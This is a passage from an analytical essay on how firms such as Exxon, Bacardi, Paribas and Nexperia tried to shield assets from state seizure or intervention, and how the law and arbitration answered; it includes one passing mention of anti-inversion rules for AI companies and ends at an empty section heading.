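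Exxon had little to bargain with. Howard Page, who had negotiated for the company in the 1950s and 1960s, told one of his successors that he had "at least had the appearance of having a gun", while the new team had nothing. The company therefore cooperated and tried to remain a customer. Days after the takeover, it signed a contract to buy an average of 965,000 barrels a day, almost two-thirds of what Creole produced in 1974.

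The companies also sold technical and marketing services to the new state firms, under renewable two-year contracts, for 10 to 20 cents a barrel. On a million barrels a day, the fees would be $37 million to $73 million a year, before the cost of providing the services. At the higher rate, seven years of fees would match Creole's compensation. The state needed these contracts too, because the parent companies controlled the most advanced technology and the foreign sales, although nearly all the industry's employees were Venezuelan. The commission had advised studying the world tanker market in case the companies broke off relations, as they had with Mexico.

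The demands continued despite the cooperation. Within months the government sued Creole for $231 million in back taxes, almost half of what it had just paid the company. Pratt reports that the dispute lasted until 1986, when Exxon agreed that neither side owed the other anything.

The new owner then spent heavily to repair the damage. Capital investment rose more than tenfold between 1975 and 1982, and drilling more than quadrupled. Yet output in 1985 was only 45 percent of its 1970 level. Çakır Melek attributes much of this to the loss of foreign experts, whose skills the larger domestic workforce could not quickly replace. But part of the fall was deliberate, since Pérez's government wanted to conserve reserves and the commission had recommended producing as little light oil as possible.

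### Contracts against a second seizure

By the early 1990s oil was cheap and Venezuela was short of money. Pérez, president again, invited foreign companies back. The main attraction was the Orinoco Belt, which held perhaps 250 billion barrels of recoverable oil. The oil was so thick that special plants, called upgraders, had to process it before ordinary refineries could use it. Exxon stayed out of the first round of heavy-oil contracts, partly because of the earlier tax claim. It acquired its main project, Cerro Negro, by merging with Mobil in 1999.

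The contracts ran for 35 years because an upgrader takes many years to pay for itself. The royalty, a share of the value of production, started at 1 percent, and the projects paid the ordinary company tax of 34 percent instead of the much higher oil rate. Several features were meant to deter a second seizure. PDVSA, the state oil company, was a partner in each project and promised to compensate its partners if the government singled them out for harmful measures. Disputes would go to arbitration abroad, before a private tribunal whose decisions courts in most countries will enforce. Most of Cerro Negro's oil went to a Louisiana refinery that Mobil and PDVSA owned jointly, so that an American company controlled part of the supply chain.

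The promised compensation protected investors least when oil prices were high, which is when seizures are most likely. At Cerro Negro, PDVSA guaranteed its partners roughly the income they would have earned with oil at $27 a barrel. If a seizure came when oil was at $60, the contract protected less than half of that price.

### From higher royalties to majority control

Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998. A new oil law in 2001 set a standard royalty of 30 percent and required a state majority in new projects, but it left the Orinoco contracts alone. In 2004 the government raised the Orinoco royalty from 1 percent to 16.67 percent. In 2006 it raised the total to 33.3 percent and the income tax rate to 50 percent. Early in 2007 it ordered the companies to give PDVSA at least 60 percent of each project.

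On a barrel that sells for $50 and costs $15 to produce, the tax changes alone cut the owners' profit by about three-fifths. Under the original terms, they pay 50 cents in royalty and $11.73 in tax, and keep $22.77. Under the 2006 terms, they keep $9.17. But if the owners had planned for oil at $20 a barrel, they would have expected to keep only $3.17 under the original terms. The government could therefore take most of the gain from higher prices and still leave the companies better off than they had expected to be, which helps explain why most of them stayed.

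Chávez had weakened Venezuela's ability to run the fields by dismissing about 18,000 PDVSA employees, including many of its engineers, after a strike that began in December 2002. This loss of expertise might have been a reason to treat foreign partners more gently, but high oil prices gave the government the money to do without them, and state oil companies from other countries were offering to come in. If they left, the foreign partners could not take the wells and upgraders, which had already cost $11 billion.

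Venezuela's new terms cost some oil companies more than others. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused the terms in June 2007 and left, while Chevron, BP, Total and Statoil stayed.

| Project | Private shares before | Private shares after |
|---|---|---|
| Cerro Negro | ExxonMobil 41.7%, BP 16.7% | BP 16.7% |
| Hamaca | ConocoPhillips 40%, Chevron 30% | Chevron 30% |
| Sincor | Total 47%, Statoil 15% | Total 30.3%, Statoil 9.7% |
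| Petrozuata | ConocoPhillips 50.1% | None |

PDVSA gained its majority in Cerro Negro and Hamaca by taking over the shares of the companies that left, so BP and Chevron kept their percentage stakes. They still lost control and paid higher taxes. None of Total and Statoil's partners left, so the two companies had to give up about a third of their holdings, for roughly $1.1 billion.

According to Pratt, Exxon made its decision because the heavy-oil projects were growing more expensive and would take decades to repay, and management did not believe that Chávez would keep to any terms for that long. Exxon also wanted other governments to see that it would defend its contracts. The decision meant giving up a planned $3 billion petrochemical complex and a larger gas project in Venezuela.

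### Frozen accounts and arbitration awards

Exxon had prepared for a legal fight while it was still producing oil in Venezuela. In 2005 and 2006 it placed a Dutch holding company between its American parent and its Venezuelan projects. This changed the legal ownership but left the oil and the managers where they were. The Netherlands had an investment treaty with Venezuela, and the United States did not. In 2010 arbitrators accepted the move as legitimate protection against a future nationalization, but they refused to hear complaints about the royalty and tax increases that were already in dispute when Exxon reorganized. A company that wants this protection therefore has to reorganize before the dispute starts.

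In January 2008 Exxon persuaded a court in London to freeze up to $12 billion of PDVSA's assets worldwide. Chávez's government responded by stopping oil sales to the company. In March another judge lifted the order because PDVSA had little property in England, the contract dispute belonged in New York, and Exxon had not shown that PDVSA was likely to hide its assets. A much smaller freeze, on about $300 million in New York bank accounts, stayed in place and proved more useful.

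Both companies brought claims against PDVSA under the contracts and against the Venezuelan state under the Dutch treaty. The treaty cases went to ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes.

| Company and basis of claim | Award | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil, contract | $908 million (2011) | Settled in 2012 for about $750 million after deductions |
| ExxonMobil, treaty | $1.6 billion (2014) | Mostly annulled in 2017; claim brought again; still in dispute |
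| ConocoPhillips, contract | $2 billion (2018) | About $0.8 billion collected before payments stopped in 2019 |
| ConocoPhillips, treaty | $8.7 billion (2019) | Upheld in January 2025 |

The $27 clause kept Exxon's contract award far below the $12 billion the company had tried to freeze. It also helped to undo the treaty award, because the annulment committee found that the tribunal had not dealt properly with the limit. NPR's *Oil giant ExxonMobil left Venezuela years ago. Now it's considering a return* (2026) reports that a US court ordered Venezuela to pay the company more than $985 million in September 2025.

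Exxon's contract settlement was close to the value of Cerro Negro in its 2007 accounts, about $750 million. Some $300 million of the settlement came from the frozen New York accounts. ConocoPhillips holds much larger awards but has collected less than a fifth of the roughly $4.5 billion it wrote off. It received its first payments only after seizing PDVSA's oil and terminals on Caribbean islands in 2018, which disrupted Venezuela's exports. Both companies collected when they controlled something that PDVSA needed or could not move.

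The largest such asset is Citgo, PDVSA's refining company in the United States. Creditors, including ConocoPhillips, persuaded a federal court to order the sale of Citgo's parent company. *Paul Singer's Elliott positioned to win Venezuela's forced sale of Citgo Petroleum* (Blum, 2026) reports that a subsidiary of the investment firm Elliott was close to completing the purchase by January 2026. Venezuela had bought refineries abroad to secure buyers for its oil, which put billions of dollars of sunk investment within reach of American courts. In 1938, Mexico had little more than cargoes exposed to foreign courts, and sovereign immunity protected them. Countries that consent to arbitration give up much of that immunity.

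### Coming back in 2026

American forces removed President Nicolás Maduro, Chávez's successor, in January 2026. President Trump then urged oil executives to invest in Venezuela, and ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, replied that the country was "uninvestable". The interim government under Delcy Rodríguez rewrote the oil law, reforming taxes and royalties and giving private companies more control over operations. Under one new type of contract, described in Chambers' *Oil & Gas 2026* (2026), a private company runs a field for a state firm and takes on all the management, cost and risk.

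Companies that had stayed in Venezuela, or had less to settle, were the first to expand or return. Chevron expanded, and BP returned in August with partners from the Gulf, as Euronews reported in *BP returns to Venezuela as post-Maduro energy opening accelerates* (2026). The Italian company Eni had stayed through the Chávez and Maduro years, and Venezuela owed it more than $2.3 billion. A new agreement in September improved its chances of recovering that money, according to Offshore Engineer's *Eni's Venezuela Expansion Opens Path to Recover $2.3B Debt* (2026). Eni's case shows that a company can avoid expropriation and still not be paid. The debt also gave Eni a reason to invest more, since a growing oil industry is more likely to pay what it owes.

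ExxonMobil signed a non-binding memorandum with PDVSA on 9 November 2026 that specifies no field. MarineLink's *ExxonMobil Takes First Step Toward Venezuela Oil Return* (2026) quotes a company statement that any investment would need stable policies, clear regulations, strong investment protections and competitive returns. Woods had said the previous month that there was still "a way to go". ConocoPhillips's chief economist, Helen Currie, told a conference in October that a recovery would take at least a decade and tens of billions of dollars, and that investors first needed a durable legal framework and reasonable taxes, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *ConocoPhillips Economist Says Venezuela Oil Recovery Could Take at Least a Decade*.

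For now, Washington provides the companies' strongest protection. The proceeds of Venezuelan oil sales pass through an account managed by the US Treasury. An audit described in Naharnet's *US returns over $12 bn in oil proceeds to Venezuela* (2026) found that sales since January totaled $12.26 billion and that the United States had returned almost 99 percent of the money. In August the White House announced that the Pentagon would take a 35 percent stake in North American Blue Energy Partners, a large private producer in Venezuela, according to the International Bar Association's *Venezuela*. The US government is becoming a shareholder in the producer, whereas Kennecott had tried to give the government a stake in its Chilean mine through loans and insurance.

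These arrangements could deter a seizure more effectively than a compensation clause, because the US government controls the money before the Venezuelan government receives it. But they depend on both governments' policies, and a heavy-oil project takes decades to recover its investment. Under the new operating contracts, the private company supplies all the capital. Once it has built an upgrader, it will have more to lose than its predecessors did when they shared the cost with PDVSA.

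## Moving ownership abroad: Bacardi in 1960 and Paribas in 1981

ExxonMobil's Dutch holding company let it sue under a treaty, but the oilfields remained in Venezuela, where the government could take them. A firm can save more if some of its property is not tied to a place, such as brands, recipes and shares in foreign companies, which can be transferred by signing documents. Title to such property moved abroad at both Bacardi, a Cuban rum maker, and Paribas, the largest French investment bank, before their own governments took them over. Cuba never got the Bacardi brand in other countries, but the French state regained control of Paribas's Swiss bank within three years, mostly by negotiation.

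### Bacardi's plants, trademarks and yeast

Bacardi began in Santiago de Cuba in 1862. Fortune (2014) describes it as Cuba's first multinational because it started bottling in Spain in 1910. It made rum in Mexico from 1931 and in Puerto Rico from 1936. Cocktail Wonk's *Bacardi Rum Distilleries Around the World* dates Bacardi's distillery at La Galarza in Mexico to 1956 and the one at Cataño in Puerto Rico to 1958. The company had commercial reasons to produce abroad. Rum from Puerto Rico, for instance, entered the rest of the United States duty-free.

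The transfer of the trademarks is harder to date. The Cuban parent still owned them in 1940, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Bacardi Corporation of America v. Domenech* that Puerto Rico could not stop the parent's American licensee from using them there. A company statement, Bacardi (2012), says the trademarks were out of Cuba before the revolutionary forces "took control". That could mean before January 1959, when Fidel Castro's rebels won the civil war, or before October 1960, when his government took the company.

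The two dates imply different motives. José Bosch, who ran Bacardi, had given money to Castro's rebellion, so a transfer before 1959 was more likely a precaution against the dictator Fulgencio Batista, or against civil war generally, than against a socialist seizure. A transfer in 1959 or 1960 would be asset flight in the strict sense.

Bacardi could also move a physical asset, the single strain of yeast that all its distilleries used. A master blender calls it "the biggest asset the company has" in the Los Angeles Times' *Bacardi, and its yeast, await a return to Cuba* (2011). The company had sent the strain to Puerto Rico and Mexico, and when the takeover came, loyal employees killed the yeast in Cuba. The newspaper, drawing on Tom Gjelten's history *Bacardi and the Long Fight for Cuba*, reports that Daniel Bacardi had planned this. According to the company's statement, the staff had a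 day's warning because the officials had to catch a flight to Santiago. Yeast suits asset flight unusually well because a small sample is as good as the whole stock, and the owner loses nothing by destroying the original.

On 13 October 1960 a Cuban law nationalized 382 businesses, and within two days officials had made Bacardi's executives sign an expropriation document. Cuba took the distillery, the breweries and the offices and paid no compensation. According to Bacardi's *The Bacardí Story*, the company kept operating in the United States, Mexico, Puerto Rico, Spain and the Bahamas. The trade journal Brauwelt reports that Cuba made rum in the old distillery and for a time sold it as Bacardi, until it lost the trademark cases abroad and switched to another name.

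### Why foreign courts protected the brand

A trademark is a separate right in each country that registers it. A Cuban decree could transfer the Cuban registration, but it could transfer an American or British one only if the courts there gave the decree effect, which they had long been unwilling to do.

The best-known precedent concerned the Carthusian monks who made Chartreuse liqueur. France seized their property in 1903, and a liquidator sold the business and its brand. The monks took their secret recipe to Tarragona in Spain and kept making the liqueur there. In 1910 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that they still owned the name in England, and the US Supreme Court reached much the same result a year later. American courts applied the same principle to Cuba. In 1972 a federal appeals court let the exiled owners of a Cuban drinks company keep its American trademark,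 because Cuba's decree had no effect on property in the United States.

The monks had not moved title to anything before the seizure, so Bacardi might also have kept its brand in much of the world without transferring it. The transfer still helped, because it denied Cuba an argument that some courts might have accepted. If the Cuban company had owned the foreign trademarks in 1960, Cuba could have argued that it had merely replaced the shareholders and that the company still owned everything it had owned before.

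The Arechabala family shows what can happen to owners who have a good legal claim but no business abroad. José Arechabala left the Basque town of Gordejuela for Cuba in 1862, Balana Vicente writes in a law journal article. According to the Center for a Free Cuba, an advocacy group, the family started making rum in 1878, registered the Havana Club name in 1934 and lost the company to the government on 1 January 1960. The family did not restart production in exile. Its American registration lapsed in 1973, and a Cuban state company registered the name in the United States in 1976. In 1993 Cuba formed a joint venture with the French drinks group Pernod Ricard, which sold Havana Club around the world.

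The Arechabalas lost the American registration because they stopped using and renewing it, so no American court had to enforce the seizure. Bacardi bought the family's claim in the 1990s and began a long fight for the name. A 1998 US law barred American courts from upholding rights in a confiscated trademark without the original owner's consent, and an appeals court in New York ruled against Pernod Ricard's venture in 2000. Spain's Supreme Court ruled for the venture in 2011, and the US trademark office renewed the Cuban registration in 2016. In response, Congress passed another law, which DW describes as explicitly supporting Bacardi's claims.

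The plants in Mexico and Puerto Rico therefore probably helped Bacardi more than the transfer of title did. They let it keep selling rum under its own name from the day of the seizure, so no trademark lapsed and customers had no reason to accept a substitute. Their earnings also paid for the lawsuits. Moving the legal home was easy by comparison, and in 1965 Bacardi International moved again, from the Bahamas to Bermuda. The company's heritage page presents this move as a step towards growth in Europe.

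### Paribas before the nationalization law

Paribas had prepared for a seizure once before, in 1977, when the French left might have won the coming elections. Its board set up ventures in Spain, Italy, West Germany and England to get as much capital as possible out of French jurisdiction, according to the company history *Compagnie Financiere de Paribas*. The left lost, but in May 1981 the Socialist François Mitterrand won the presidency on a programme that included nationalizing the large private banks.

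By then about half of the bank's profits came from abroad, where it employed less than a tenth of its staff. Its chairman, Pierre Moussa, had old friends among the new ministers and hoped for a compromise. Brooks (1981), in *Paribas, France's Largest Bank, Rocked by Asset Stripping Scandal*, reports that he proposed to separate the international business from the French bank and let the state own only 20 percent of it. Moussa argued that foreign clients and partners would leave a state bank. White (1981), in *An unacceptable face*, mentions a contract with an American oil company that had a clause allowing cancellation if Paribas was nationalized.

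Some partners said the same in public. Ira Wender ran A.G. Becker, an American investment bank in which Paribas had a stake. He told Multinational Monitor (1981) that there was "no question" of keeping a partner that the French state controlled. Such warnings helped Moussa's case, so they are weak evidence of what the partners would do once the law had passed.

The Cabinet decided to take the whole group, and the bill that went to parliament in September included only a promise to sell the foreign holdings later. The compensation for shareholders was also low. *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission spéciale*, a French Senate report on the bill (Fourcade, Chérioux and Dailly, 1981), reprints figures from Jacques de Fouchier, Moussa's predecessor. The bill valued a Paribas share at about 227 francs, while the company's own estimate in June 1981 was 608 francs. The company had reason to estimate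 high, but the bill's formula used the parent's own accounts and left out most of what its subsidiaries earned, a serious omission for a holding company.

### How the Swiss and Belgian holdings left

The parent company held all its important foreign subsidiaries through other companies in the group, sometimes jointly with foreign partners. Parliament could nationalize the parent, but whoever controlled a company further down the chain could sell its shares without asking parliament.

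According to Brooks, whose account is the fullest, Moussa then moved the formal ownership of almost $200 million of the group's international assets to Paribas Suisse, its bank in Geneva. He also moved shares in Paribas Suisse from the French parent to other subsidiaries. In October 1981 Pargesa Holding, a Swiss finance company, offered to buy control of Paribas Suisse. The finance minister, Jacques Delors, made Moussa announce that Paribas opposed the bid. The bid succeeded anyway because the parent no longer held enough shares to block it.

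Some of Pargesa's backers already had ties to Paribas. *Demise*, a history of A.G. Becker on agbecker.us by one of the firm's former executives, lists Becker among the backers, along with Power Corporation of Canada, the Belgian group Frère-Bourgeois and a Volvo finance company. Paribas owned a stake in Becker and a fifth of Power Corporation. The reported price was about $414 million for 60 percent of the Swiss bank.

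De Fouchier's figures, and those in a later report by the French Sénat, show how the group's holdings changed.

| Company | End of 1980 | November 1981 | May 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paribas Suisse | 72.1% | 40% | 70% |
| Cobepa (Belgium) | 59.6% | 35% | 37% |

In November 1981, half of Paribas's remaining 40 percent belonged to a company it owned equally with the London bank S.G. Warburg, so Paribas had less control than the table suggests.

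Cobepa, a Belgian investment company, probably left the Paribas group mainly because Paribas Suisse did. In November 1981 Paribas Suisse owned 25.9 percent of Cobepa and the rest of the group owned 35 percent, for a total of 60.9 percent, close to the group's old holding. When Paribas lost control of Paribas Suisse, it therefore also lost its majority in Cobepa. White reports rumours of a separate bid in Brussels, which may also have contributed.

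As a precaution, the French authorities had suspended trading in the shares of the companies due for nationalization from 9 to 29 September, according to the Commission des opérations de bourse's *Rapport au Président de la République* (1981). The suspension protected buyers and sellers of Paribas shares in Paris while the government settled its terms, but it did not prevent shares in a Geneva bank from changing hands.

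The loss was smaller than the uproar suggested. Brooks puts the Swiss bank at nearly 40 percent of Paribas's international holdings. But when Paribas recalculated its 1980 results using the reduced stakes, the foreign share of group profit fell only from 54.2 to 52.2 percent. If French profits stayed the same, the group's total profit would have fallen about 4 percent. The ministers must have worried more that other subsidiaries would follow.

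### The chairman's trial

The prime minister, Pierre Mauroy, said that Moussa had "the mentality of an emigrant", a reference to the aristocrats who fled the French Revolution. The bank's board disowned Moussa, its chairman, and he resigned on 21 October. Three directors ran companies that the state was also about to nationalise, so they had their own relations with the government to protect. According to White, the government then came close to sequestering Paribas to keep the rest of the group together.

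The government could not find an offence in the separation of the Swiss bank, so it turned to an older customs file. In November 1980, under the previous president, customs officers had raided Paribas and found details of 450 illegal Swiss accounts that the bank had opened for clients. They also accused the bank of smuggling gold coins worth $6.75 million to Canada for a French industrialist and replacing some of the valuable coins with ordinary ones. Banks usually settled such matters with a fine. On 9 November 1981 prosecutors charged Moussa and three senior members of the exchange department, who faced up to five years in prison.

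The court later acquitted Moussa and his colleagues of all charges, according to the Becker history. That source links the charges to the sale of the subsidiaries, but the two reports from 1981, written closer to the events, both link them to the customs file. The chairman lived in France, so he had to clear his name in a French court even though the shares were in Geneva.

### What the state got back

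De Fouchier, then seventy, came out of retirement to run the bank until the state took over. He told the Senate that Paribas faced a much larger danger than Pargesa, because nearly all its partnership agreements let a partner buy back its shares if the other side's owners changed. If enough partners used this right, they would legally break up the bank's foreign network, without secret transfers. He was spending his time persuading them to wait.

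In February 1982 the French government put Jean-Yves Haberer, a senior finance official, in charge of Paribas, which signed an agreement with Pargesa the same month. Paribas's stake in the Swiss bank had risen to 47.5 percent, and the two owners agreed to run the bank jointly. In exchange for sharing control, Paribas kept its name on the bank and its international network intact. In May 1984 Pargesa sold Paribas another 22.5 percent, raising its stake to 70 percent, but Paribas still had to share management. In Belgium, Paribas held only 37 percent of Cobepa but remained by far the largest shareholder, and a Paribas executive chaired the company.

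In a 1984 report, the French Senate found that Paribas's foreign business had survived the nationalization with little visible damage, and that the group had opened four branches and six offices abroad since 1982. Foreign activities supplied more than 99 percent of the group's consolidated profit in 1982. The opposition held a majority in the Senate and had fought the nationalization, so the Senate had little reason to overstate how well the group had done.

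The partners' threats were a poor guide to what they did later. Warburg, whose chairman does not appear in the public quarrel of 1981, ended its cross-shareholdings with Paribas in 1983. Becker's president had refused to work with a state-owned bank, but Becker needed capital, which left it less free to object to the source. Wender resigned in July 1982 after heavy losses, and Paribas and Warburg took majority control. That October Becker needed some $85 million over a single weekend to satisfy American regulators, and Warburg supplied it. By May 1984 state-owned Paribas held all of Becker.

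The Suez group, the other large financial company on the list, suffered more. The state split several of its banks off from the group and left it a minority shareholder in the largest of them. Suez had controlled other businesses through long chains of small holdings and personal ties between directors, and nationalization did not transfer those ties to the state. Its former private associates then fought it for the Victoire insurance group by buying shares on the market, so they did not have to move anything abroad. In June 1983 Suez conceded them majority control and settled for a minority stake large enough to block major decisions.

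A later French government sold Paribas to private investors in January 1987, according to BNP Paribas' *Soon you can become a shareholder of the Paribas Group*. Cobepa eventually returned to the group, and BNP Paribas' *Reorientation of Cobepa's investment strategy* puts the merged bank's stake at 58.7 percent, almost exactly what Paribas had held before 1981.

### Back-dated rules against stripping assets

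In December 1981 Dumont, Beaudeau and other Communist senators proposed an inquiry into the Paribas affair that would suggest ways to annul the effects of the transactions (*Proposition de résolution tendant à la création d'une commission d'enquête*, 1981). They did so two months after Paribas had lost control of its Swiss bank, which suggests that French law offered no ready way to annul those effects.

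British governments had tried to settle the problem in advance by including rules against dissipating assets before the takeover in the laws that nationalized coal (1946), steel (1949), and aircraft and shipbuilding (1977). In outline, such a rule sets a date before the law passes. From that date, a company due to be nationalized can carry on its ordinary business, but its new owner can later challenge a gift, a sale for too little or a purchase for too much if the business didn't need it. A tribunal can then order those who gained to repay the money or return the property.

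Such a rule would come too late unless it were back-dated. The Labour government announced its plan to nationalize shipbuilding in July 1974, but the Act did not become law until March 1977. Owners would have had more than two and a half years to strip their companies lawfully.

Britain's method of setting compensation made the rule more necessary, because a fixed payment gives owners a reason to remove assets before nationalization. The 1977 Act based compensation on the shares' value between September 1973 and February 1974, before Labour took office. This protected owners from the fall in value that the threat of nationalization would cause, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld the scheme in 1986.

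Suppose the state will pay £100 million for a company, based on its value in the reference period. Before the takeover, the company sells its own shareholders a foreign subsidiary worth £30 million for £10 million. The state then pays £100 million for a company worth £80 million, and the shareholders gain £20 million. A tribunal can order them to pay it back.

The form of the takeover also affects what a government can recover. The coal law transferred the mines and left the old companies in existence, while the steel and aircraft laws transferred the companies' shares. A company remains the same legal person when its shares change hands, so it can sue to recover property that its former managers gave away.

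Spain expropriated Rumasa, a family-owned conglomerate, in 1983. Williams & Humbert, a British sherry company in the group, had earlier assigned its Dry Sack trademarks to a Jersey company held for the family. Under its new management, Williams & Humbert sued in England to recover them. The family argued that the lawsuit was an attempt to enforce a Spanish confiscation in Britain. The House of Lords rejected this defence in 1986 and let the claim go ahead, because Spain had taken shares in Spanish companies and the English company was asserting rights that it said it had always had. Owners who move a trademark to another company may therefore still lose it if a state takes over the company that assigned it, since that company can sue to recover it.

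A British-style rule probably would not have kept Paribas Suisse for the French state. If the subsidiary in the example is sold for its full £30 million in cash, the company is still worth £100 million and there is nothing to repay, although the subsidiary is gone. Pargesa appears to have paid a substantial price. At the exchange rate in de Fouchier's documents, the Swiss bank had about $180 million in capital and reserves at the end of 1980. Sixty percent of that is under $110 million, about a quarter of the reported price. The assets that Moussa added in 1981 would narrow the gap, but probably not close it. A rule against dissipation is designed to recover money, but France mostly lost control of a network. To keep the network together, a government would have to forbid all sales without its consent, whatever the price, which would also stop many sales unrelated to the takeover.

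Choosing the cutoff date is also difficult, and it would be for anti-inversion rules aimed at AI companies. If the cutoff is the day a government announces its plans, the rule would not cover firms that anticipated those plans and moved assets earlier. Paribas had started moving capital abroad in 1977, and Bacardi may have moved its trademarks before Castro came to power. An earlier cutoff would cover more of these moves, but it would also put years of ordinary transactions in doubt, and buyers who had paid a fair price could lose what they bought.

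Once property has left the country, a state needs foreign authorities to enforce even a well-drafted rule. A French tribunal could have ordered Pargesa to return the shares, but only Swiss authorities could have made it comply. De Fouchier warned the senators that shareholders might sue abroad and ask judges to sequester the bank's foreign assets, and that fair compensation was the only good defence. In January 1982 the French Constitutional Council struck down the bill's compensation formula, and the final law paid shareholders more. Cuba had offered the Bacardi family no compensation, which gave foreign courts one more reason to leave the brand with its old owners.

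## Nexperia: the Dutch state intervenes, 2025 to 2026

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government restricted what Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese electronics group Wingtech, could do with its assets, because it believed that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was already moving them abroad. The Dutch government acted faster than France, which lost Paribas's Swiss bank while its parliament was still debating the nationalization bill. By December 2026 Nexperia still had its European factories but had lost control of its Chinese ones, and a Dutch court and a Chinese court had issued conflicting orders about the company.

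### Two halves of a chipmaker

Nexperia grew out of the chip business of the Dutch company Philips. Wingtech paid more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) for Nexperia between 2018 and 2020, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia's China Assets Amid Control Battle*. Nexperia's chips are simple, but carmakers need large numbers of them for headlights, airbags and brakes.

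Nexperia's silicon wafers, thin discs that each hold many chips, are made mostly in Germany and Britain. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut up the wafers and package and test the chips. The Chinese plants needed European wafers, and the European factories needed plants to finish the wafers they made. Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economics minister, wanted to preserve this mutual dependence because he thought it made Europe's supply safer.

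Wingtech was under American export restrictions, and Nexperia's managers worried that these would extend to Nexperia. Van Gerven (2025) reports in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* that they asked the ministry in late 2023 to help Nexperia gain recognition as a Dutch company. Britain had already made Nexperia give up a wafer factory in Wales. Zhang resisted the governance changes that recognition required. The United States then adopted a "50% rule", which extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by a restricted firm. The Dutch government intervened one day after it became clear that the rule would cover Nexperia.

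### The order and the suspension

Karremans used the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which lets ministers ensure that essential goods will be available in an emergency. No minister had used it before, according to *Government intervention* by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. His order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff for a year. Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn't Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov't Lifting Order* reports that the order covered 30 entities worldwide.

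The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes a narrower measure, under which the minister could block or reverse harmful decisions while normal production continued. On either account, the order could stop a transfer before it happened, whereas the British laws against dissipating assets let a new owner challenge one afterwards.

On 1 October several of Zhang's fellow directors petitioned the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes within companies. The chamber suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote, and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. Wingtech appealed to the Supreme Court in November and, according to Just Auto, complained that the judges had made the first rulings in a single day without hearing its side.

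Wingtech also accused the Dutch state of coordinating the two actions. The government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) had called the court case "completely separate" from the order. The two were legally separate, since the directors brought the case and the court could have refused them. But on 3 December Karremans told parliament, in the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), that the state had joined the case and supported the directors' requests because the measures they wanted would further reduce the risk that had prompted his order.

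China responded on 4 October by requiring export licences for deliveries from Nexperia's Chinese sites. The Dutch government had kept its order secret until others revealed it on 12 October. Chip shortages stopped production at some of Nexperia's customers. According to a timeline in Caixin Global's *Wingtech demands return of Nexperia control after Dutch freeze pause* (2025), the United States agreed on 30 October to suspend the 50% rule for a year. Two days later, Washington and Beijing announced a deal to restart the exports.

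Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after seven weeks. China was granting licences again, and he saw no sign that Nexperia was still transferring assets improperly. The company still had to tell him if it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites. The court's measures stayed in force, so Wingtech did not get its votes back.

### What Zhang allegedly moved

In the ministry's first *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), of 14 October, Karremans accused Zhang of improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign entity he owned that was not part of Nexperia. A second *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), of 19 November, adds that there were plans to close or greatly reduce the European factories and research sites once the transfer had gone far enough. Karremans claimed that without the order, wafer production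 would soon have left Europe. Neither letter identifies any specific machine, patent or sum of money.

Most of the details come from unnamed sources. The Standard's *Dutch government took control of Nexperia over fears it was being gutted* cites sources in The Hague who said Zhang had already sent chip designs and machine settings from the Manchester factory to a Wingtech plant in China. They said equipment from Hamburg was to follow, and that Zhang planned to dismiss 40 percent of the European staff and close a research centre in Munich. Bloomberg Government's *Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure* (2025) also cites unnamed people, who described plans to ship machines from Germany and Britain and to transfer patents to China.

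These accounts differ on where the assets were going. If Zhang was moving them to a company he personally owned, he was harming Wingtech's other shareholders as well as Nexperia. If they were going to a Wingtech plant, Wingtech may have been reorganizing its own business, as companies often do, although the Dutch government could still object to the result.

The allegation about money has better support. The court's preliminary opinion of October 2025, as summarized by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), describes very large wafer orders to WSS, a financially troubled Chinese sister company in which Zhang had a stake. The news aggregator Particle News, in *Netherlands tightens control of Nexperia as court details misconduct*, puts the orders at up to $200 million, far more than Nexperia needed. That would be about a tenth of Nexperia's yearly revenue, but an aggregator is a weak source for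 the figure.

Zhang's lawyer gave a different account of the European factories at a hearing in January 2026. According to IO+'s *Nexperia planned to sell some European fabs, lawyer reveals*, Nexperia had studied selling the Hamburg and Manchester factories, under the name Project Rainbow, to reduce the risk of American blacklisting. The lawyer said the company had dropped the idea as unrealistic. IO+ also reports the lawyer as saying that Nexperia had cut back heavily in Europe and moved activities and systems to China. If that report is accurate, the two sides disagree more about why work moved than about whether it did.

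The Enterprise Chamber first decides whether there are valid reasons to doubt how a company is run. If there are, it appoints investigators, and it can find mismanagement and dismiss directors or annul decisions only after they report. On 11 February 2026 it found valid reasons to doubt how Nexperia was run and ordered an investigation, according to the court's own summary, Rechtspraak's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. The investigation was still open that November.

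| Alleged conduct | Main source | Position of the Enterprise Chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer orders to WSS despite Zhang's stake | Fellow directors | A conflict of interest "handled without due care" |
| Curbs on European managers, and plans to dismiss them | Fellow directors | Indications, under investigation |
| Broken agreements with the ministry | Ministry and directors | Indications, under investigation |
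| Designs and machine settings sent from Manchester | Unnamed sources | Not mentioned in the February summary |
| Plans to ship machines and transfer patents | Unnamed sources | Not mentioned in the February summary |
| Obstruction by Wingtech after October 2025 | Nexperia | Found in November 2026 to be an "abuse of law" |

Both the court and Zhang's lawyer connect the changes at Nexperia with American sanctions, and neither suggests that Zhang expected the Dutch state to step in. If the transfers took place, Zhang was probably trying to protect the business from American sanctions and provoked the Dutch government by doing so. Venezuela's oil companies may likewise have hastened their own nationalization.

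### How the Chinese factories broke away

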